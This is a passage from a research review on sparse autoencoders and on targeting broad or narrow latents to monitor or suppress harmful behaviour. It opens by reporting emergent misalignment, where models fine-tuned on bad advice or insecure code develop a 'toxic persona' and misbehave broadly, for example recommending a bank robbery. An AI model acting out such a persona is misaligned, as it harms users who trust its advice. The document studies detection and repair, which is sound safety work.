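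However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment depends heavily on superficial properties of the training data, such as response length, and finds only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why misalignment generalises so broadly. The steering experiments are good evidence that certain latents can cause or reduce misconduct, but they don't show that the same latents cause misalignment in every model that becomes misaligned.

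### Why the broad fault is easier to learn

A model trained on bad financial advice could in principle learn to give bad advice only about finance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Soligo, Turner and colleagues that the general solution is much easier to reach than this narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability.

A small calculation illustrates how this can happen. Let a financial question have the activation (1, 0.5), where the first number stands for a request for advice and the second for finance. Other requests for advice are (1, 0). Suppose fine-tuning adds a weight vector w, and the harmfulness of the answer to a question x is w·x. Training on bad financial advice then requires w·(1, 0.5) = 1, and many choices of w satisfy this, including these two:

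| Solution | w | Length of w | Harm on financial questions | Harm on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | (0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| General | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.89 | 1 | 0.8 |

The narrow solution needs a change more than twice as large as the general solution does, because it can use only the small, finance-specific part of the activation. Training on only financial questions, starting from w = 0, moves w along (1, 0.5), so it ends at the general solution. The data contains no other questions, so training does not penalise changes in how the model answers them.

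Real fine-tuning is more complicated, but Zhang and colleagues report a pattern that fits this picture. Test questions whose activations overlapped more with those of the training questions tended to shift in a more similar direction after fine-tuning. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to look for one that produced a narrower fault. None clearly improved the model's behaviour on other subjects while teaching it the bad financial advice equally well. This search covered one model and one dataset, so it may have missed a narrower solution.

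The original training data may affect how far a fault spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tests this in a small artificial setting with an easy task and a hard one. For the hard task, the ratio of the fault's spread to its strength on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 when the model had seen more of the faulty behaviour in its original training. For the easy task, earlier exposure made little difference.

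### Matching the target to the cause

If one persona causes many kinds of misconduct, a developer who acts on each kind separately leaves the cause in place. Suppressing bad car advice wouldn't stop the model from recommending a bank robbery, and the developer might not think to test for that. Acting on the persona can prevent misconduct that nobody has listed, which is the main advantage of a broad target in the cost model.

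A broad latent can also reveal misalignment earlier than test questions do. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the models still scored zero for misalignment on the test questions. The models began to misbehave visibly when a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code in the training data was bad.

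However, a broad repair may leave the original fault in place. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on a small amount of good data, either secure code or correct health advice. Both almost eliminated the broad misconduct, but the model fine-tuned on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code. A developer who knows which narrow fault caused the problem therefore has reason to correct both the fault and the persona.

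Steering the broad target may still cause collateral damage. The toxic persona latent fires on villains' speech in ordinary text, so suppressing it all the time might make a model worse at writing fiction or recognising abuse. Steering only when the latent is unusually active could reduce this damage, provided the latent reliably fires when the model misbehaves.

The argument applies only where the harms have a shared cause inside the model. A well-behaved model may write a phishing email because a user disguised the request as staff training and the model has learned what such emails look like. This can happen without a malicious persona being active, so suppressing one would do little to prevent it. The developer would have to intervene on what the model has learned about phishing or on whatever led it to comply, and the breadth of the persona doesn't help in choosing the right level of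 granularity for either.

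## Can one dictionary offer several levels to intervene on?

A developer may need a broad target for one harm and a narrow one for another, but an ordinary SAE has only the levels that its training happens to produce. Developers can train SAEs of several sizes, but this takes more compute and doesn't show which latents in a large dictionary are narrower versions of a latent in a small one. Researchers have therefore tried to build single dictionaries that contain both broad and narrow latents.

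### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a design that takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE puts all its latents in one ordered list with several cut-off points. The latents before each cut-off form a smaller dictionary, which has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents after it. For Gemma 2 2B, the cut-offs came at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Leaving out a standard term that discourages unused latents, the loss adds up the errors of all the dictionaries:

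L = ‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥₙ‖²

Here ĥᵢ is the reconstruction from the latents before cut-off i. Latents early in the list contribute to every term, so training favours using them for common, general concepts, while later latents can specialise.

The extra terms also remove most of the incentive for absorption. Let fraud be p and let phishing's own part be c, both of length one and at right angles. Suppose the small dictionary contains only a fraud latent, and the full dictionary adds a phishing latent. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 times the total strength, a phishing message, p + c, produces these losses:

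| | Error of small dictionary | Error of full dictionary | Sparsity penalty | Loss in an ordinary SAE | Loss in a Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both latents fire | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| The phishing latent absorbs fraud | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

In an ordinary SAE, the phishing latent fills the gap in the fraud latent, so the gap doesn't raise the loss. The small dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE has no phishing latent, so absorption raises the loss.

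This calculation assumes that the small dictionary's latent represents fraud alone. But the innermost dictionary for Gemma has 2,048 latents, which is in the size range where separately trained SAEs had the worst hedging, the mixing of related concepts. Nested training could therefore leave broad latents with fewer gaps but more related concepts mixed in.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on artificial data with 20 features in a tree, where a child feature could occur only with its parent. In an ordinary SAE, the parent's latent stopped firing when a child was present. The Matryoshka SAE recovered parents and children separately, with only small overlaps between their directions.

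The same difference appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", because a separate latent for that name had absorbed it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a latent for female names that still fired on "Lily".

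The results for Gemma, with an average of 40 latents active per token, were:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE of the same size | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The two-point loss in explained variance is small compared with the tenfold drop in absorption, but training also took about 50% longer. Giving the larger dictionaries more weight in the loss function helped Gemma predict text from the reconstructions but increased absorption. A developer can therefore trade some reconstruction quality for more reliable broad latents, or the reverse.

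### How much do the scores show?

Matryoshka SAEs scored considerably higher than six other designs on SCR and TPP, two measures of how well ablation isolates a concept. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found them best on five of eight measures, with margins of 30–40% on SCR and absorption. Those results apply to Gemma SAEs with 40 to 200 active latents. Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead with more than 200 active latents, and they had no advantage on SCR on the smaller Pythia-160M. Bussmann and colleagues also found no clear advantage in a chess-playing model, where researchers know what the features should be.

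Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP at all, for the reasons given earlier. One of the audit's tests compared four versions of Matryoshka SAEs with different numbers of levels, each trained three times. On SCR with ten latents ablated, a different version scored best in each of the three rounds, so a developer can't use such scores to decide how many levels a dictionary should have. The case for nesting is stronger on absorption, which the audit left out, and on RAVEL, where Matryoshka SAEs also did best. RAVEL is a steadier test of changing one fact while preserving others.

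Nested training keeps early latents general, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* cautions that another training run or a different sparsity setting may not produce the same ones. A developer who retrains the SAE has to find and test the fraud latent again.

### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

A Matryoshka SAE keeps broad and narrow latents but doesn't record which narrow latents belong under which broad one. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, record it by giving each broad latent a small SAE of its own. In their design, the H-SAE, the reconstruction is

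ĥ = Σ [zⱼdⱼ + UⱼSAEⱼ(Vⱼh)]

The sum runs over the broad latents that fire. Latent j fires at strength zⱼ and adds its direction dⱼ. The matrix Vⱼ compresses the activation to a few dimensions, the small SAE activates one sublatent, and Uⱼ maps the result back to full size. The design follows Park and colleagues' account of hierarchy, in which a child's vector is the parent's vector plus a component specific to the child. A second error term, with a weight of 0.1, encourages the broad latents to reconstruct the activation on their own.

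On Gemma 2 2B, H-SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs with the same number of top-level latents, and had less absorption. Their latents also depended less on language. When Muchane and colleagues translated English sentences into French and compared the eight strongest latents for each version, the two sets differed on average by 8.4 latents out of a possible 16, against 9.8 for an ordinary SAE. A developer using an H-SAE might therefore need somewhat fewer latents to cover the same scam in several languages.

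Some sublatents are related to their parent latent without being kinds of it. One latent for marriage has sublatents for marriage, engagement and divorce, and a latent for airports has sublatents for American airports, airport size and the word "airport". Only one sublatent can fire under each parent, so if a fraud latent had sublatents for phishing and forged invoices, an email that combined the two couldn't activate both.

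Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, question how researchers decide that one latent is the parent of another. The usual test is activation coverage:

coverage = tokens on which both latents fire / tokens on which the child fires

A parent should fire whenever its child does, so its coverage of the child should be close to 1. But unrelated latents can pass this test too. Cao and colleagues describe a latent that fires on about 20% of tokens and has no discernible meaning, yet has perfect coverage of most of the interpretable latents they compared it with. In another case, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" covered a latent for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", although the time latent fired only weakly on those words.

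Their additional test asks whether both latents help to represent the child's concept. They train a linear probe to detect when the child fires, and use its direction v to calculate

score = the smaller of v·d(child) and v·d(parent)

where d is a latent's decoder direction. Suppose the probe for phishing points along (0.89, 0.45), with the first number standing for fraud. A fraud latent that writes (1, 0) and a phishing latent that writes (0, 1) score 0.45. If the supposed parent writes something unrelated to either number, the score is zero, however often the two latents fire together.

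A Tree SAE assigns each narrow latent to a parent and lets it fire only when the parent fires. Its loss, like a Matryoshka SAE's, requires reconstruction at every level. Training periodically moves unused children to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly. On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs with about 24,000 latents matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting and reconstructed activations better. They also produced substantially more pairs that passed both tests, but this result is less independent than the others because Cao and colleagues designed Tree SAEs to satisfy those tests. Many latents never fired, and some of the parent–child pairs in the trees still failed the second test.

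### What a useful hierarchy needs

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements and measured how well existing SAEs meet them. Applied to fraud and phishing, the requirements are:

| Requirement | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand what each latent represents |
| Hierarchical abstractness | The phishing latent is more specific than the fraud latent |
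| Sibling similarity | The latents under fraud resemble one another |
| Activation implication | The fraud latent fires whenever the phishing latent does |
| Activation dominance | When both fire, the fraud latent is usually at least as strong |
| Frequent refinement | When the fraud latent fires, one of its children usually fires too |
| Conditional correlation | The fraud latent fires more strongly when its strongest child does |

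They tested six kinds of SAE on three models that process images: CLIP, trained on pictures with captions; DINOv2, trained on pictures alone; and Gemma 4 E2B. Besides ordinary SAEs and H-SAEs, they included two Matryoshka designs. One is Bussmann and colleagues' nested dictionaries, and the other nests sparsity by requiring a single dictionary to give good reconstructions under several limits on how many latents can fire. The last two were EWG-SAEs, which sort latents into groups with different sparsity penalties, and matching pursuit SAEs, which build the reconstruction one latent at a time.

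Only H-SAEs come with an explicit hierarchy. For the others, Grandien and colleagues made one latent the parent of another if it fired during at least 90% of the other's activity, weighted by strength. Cao and colleagues' objection applies to this method, although Grandien and colleagues also removed any latent with more than about 300 children, which would exclude many meaningless parents. For CLIP, with about 6,140 latents in each SAE, the hierarchies looked like this:

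| SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents | Average children per parent | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,120 | 225 | 13.4 | 80 |
| EWG | 974 | 168 | 15.8 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 17.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 4.5 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 16.0 | 0 |

Matching pursuit SAEs produced no hierarchy for CLIP, probably because their similar latents rarely fire together. Most of the other SAEs had two levels, so they could offer only a broad target and a narrow one. The nested-sparsity design had more levels, but its latents became clearly more specific only from the first level to the second.

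Grandien and colleagues measured a latent's specificity by how similar the pictures that activate it are. Pictures of collies, for example, should be more alike than pictures of animals. In a good hierarchy, most children are more specific than their parents, whereas in random pairs this would be true half the time. Ordinary SAEs did well on this test, although their children rarely fired alongside their parents. Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries, did little better than chance, so the design that nearly eliminated absorption in Gemma 2 2B didn't produce a clear order from general to specific on pictures.

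H-SAEs scored close to zero. Their child latents were almost always broader than their parents or had no clear meaning, even though the design forced the latents to fire in the right combinations. A developer who chose a parent and a child from such a hierarchy would not get a broad target and a narrow one. Small scale may partly explain the low scores, since the tested H-SAEs had 361 broad latents, while Muchane and colleagues' examples for text come from versions with thousands.

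Even the better hierarchies contained some odd groupings. In the nested-sparsity SAE, the latent for birds had angels among its descendants, probably because of their wings. A latent for "pool" covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These have little in common except the word, but CLIP placed them close together because it had learned from captions.

### Soft absorption

In ordinary absorption, a broad latent stops firing. Grandien and colleagues also found a gradual form, soft absorption, in which the broad latent and a more specific one both fire, but the broad one gets weaker as the specific one gets stronger. The fraud latent might fire at full strength on a vague suggestion of fraud and only weakly on an unmistakable phishing message.

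Both Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption but remained prone to soft absorption. H-SAEs also showed soft absorption, as the strengths of parent and child features were poorly correlated. The same broad trends appeared with all three image models, which suggests that they result from how researchers train SAEs.

The earlier calculation shows how some of it can survive nested training. If the full dictionary has to reconstruct the phishing message exactly, the Matryoshka loss is lowest when the fraud latent fires at 0.95 instead of 1 and the phishing latent supplies the other 0.05. Most of the SAEs in the study limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their strength, so this can't be the full explanation. Grandien and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to rethink sparsity, and that an SAE with more active latents and a consistent hierarchy could be more useful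 than a sparser one without a consistent hierarchy.

How soft absorption affects an intervention depends on which latents the developer ablates. Suppose a phishing message is represented as (1, 1), where the first number stands for fraud and the second for what is specific to phishing. In a clean hierarchy, the fraud latent writes (1, 0) and the phishing latent writes (0, 1). With soft absorption, they might write (0.4, 0) and (0.6, 1).

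| Latents ablated | What remains, clean hierarchy | What remains, soft absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | (0, 1) | (0.6, 1) |
| Phishing | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| Both | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

### Acting on a whole family

A developer who wants to suppress fraud could ablate the fraud latent and all its children at once. As the table shows, this works even with soft absorption, because a child writes whatever the parent doesn't. It also covers kinds of fraud with no latent of their own, as long as the fraud latent fires on them. Grandien and colleagues propose this kind of joint steering as a benefit of hierarchies but don't test it.

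The HiPACE experiments by Zhang and colleagues offer indirect support. Parent and child directions had the same small effect, so the researchers conclude that the effect belongs to the whole family of directions, not to the parent alone. Reversing the parent direction also reversed the effect. However, the categories were ordinary nouns.

Acting on a whole family of latents can miss cases if the list of children is incomplete. If the latent for fake bank messages has completely absorbed fraud, the fraud latent doesn't fire on those messages, so a method that looks for latents firing together won't list the bank-message latent as its child. Acting on the family would then miss the same messages as ablating the fraud latent alone. Comparing decoder directions with a probe for fraud could reveal the missing child. H-SAEs and Tree SAEs prevent absorption between a parent and its assigned children,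 but a latent elsewhere in the dictionary can still absorb the parent.

A list can also include too much. Suppressing everything under "pool" to remove swimming pools would remove billiards too. In the hierarchies for CLIP, a parent had between 4 and 17 children on average, and each wrongly included child adds collateral damage, so a developer would have to check every child before acting on the family.

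Dai and colleagues did something similar with words for an image generator, expanding a broad name into its members, but they targeted everyday objects and didn't use SAE latents.

### Removing a child, or only watching the parent

A developer could remove one child latent and keep its parent, suppressing phishing while the model still recognises fraud, but this depends more on a clean hierarchy. With soft absorption, ablating the phishing latent in the example also removes 60% of what the message contains about fraud, which could weaken the model's ability to warn a user.

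The closest safety test again comes from image generators. Tu and colleagues' SuPLoRA targeted pornographic concepts, among others, and protected their parent concepts, but it doesn't use SAE latents. Kim and colleagues erased concepts with a Matryoshka SAE but didn't test whether it could remove a child concept and spare its parent.

A third option is to monitor the broad latent and intervene only on narrow ones. The fraud latent could flag unfamiliar schemes for a person to review, and the developer would edit activations only for well-understood kinds of fraud. The developer could also use the broad latent as a condition for a narrow intervention. For example, ablating a latent for bank messages only when the fraud latent also fires would leave genuine alerts unaffected.

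Soft absorption is a serious problem for this plan. If the fraud latent fires at 1 on vague cases and 0.4 on clear phishing, a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 misses the clear phishing. Adding the strengths of the parent and its children would help, but it would also cause more false alarms. In the HiPACE experiments, parent directions responded more strongly as Zhang and colleagues combined more child concepts, but the researchers combined them by adding stored activations rather than by running the model on new text.

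Muhamed and colleagues' guardrail for hazardous knowledge comes closest to a safety test of this option, because it intervenes only on texts that it flags. But it uses the same latents to flag a text and to intervene on it, so it doesn't test a broad monitor paired with a narrow intervention.

SAEBench includes a safety task on which nested dictionaries have been tested, unlearning hazardous biology knowledge. This task isn't among the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. The test selects latents by how often they fire on hazardous text, regardless of their level in the hierarchy, so it doesn't show whether intervening at a chosen level, or at several levels together, would work better.
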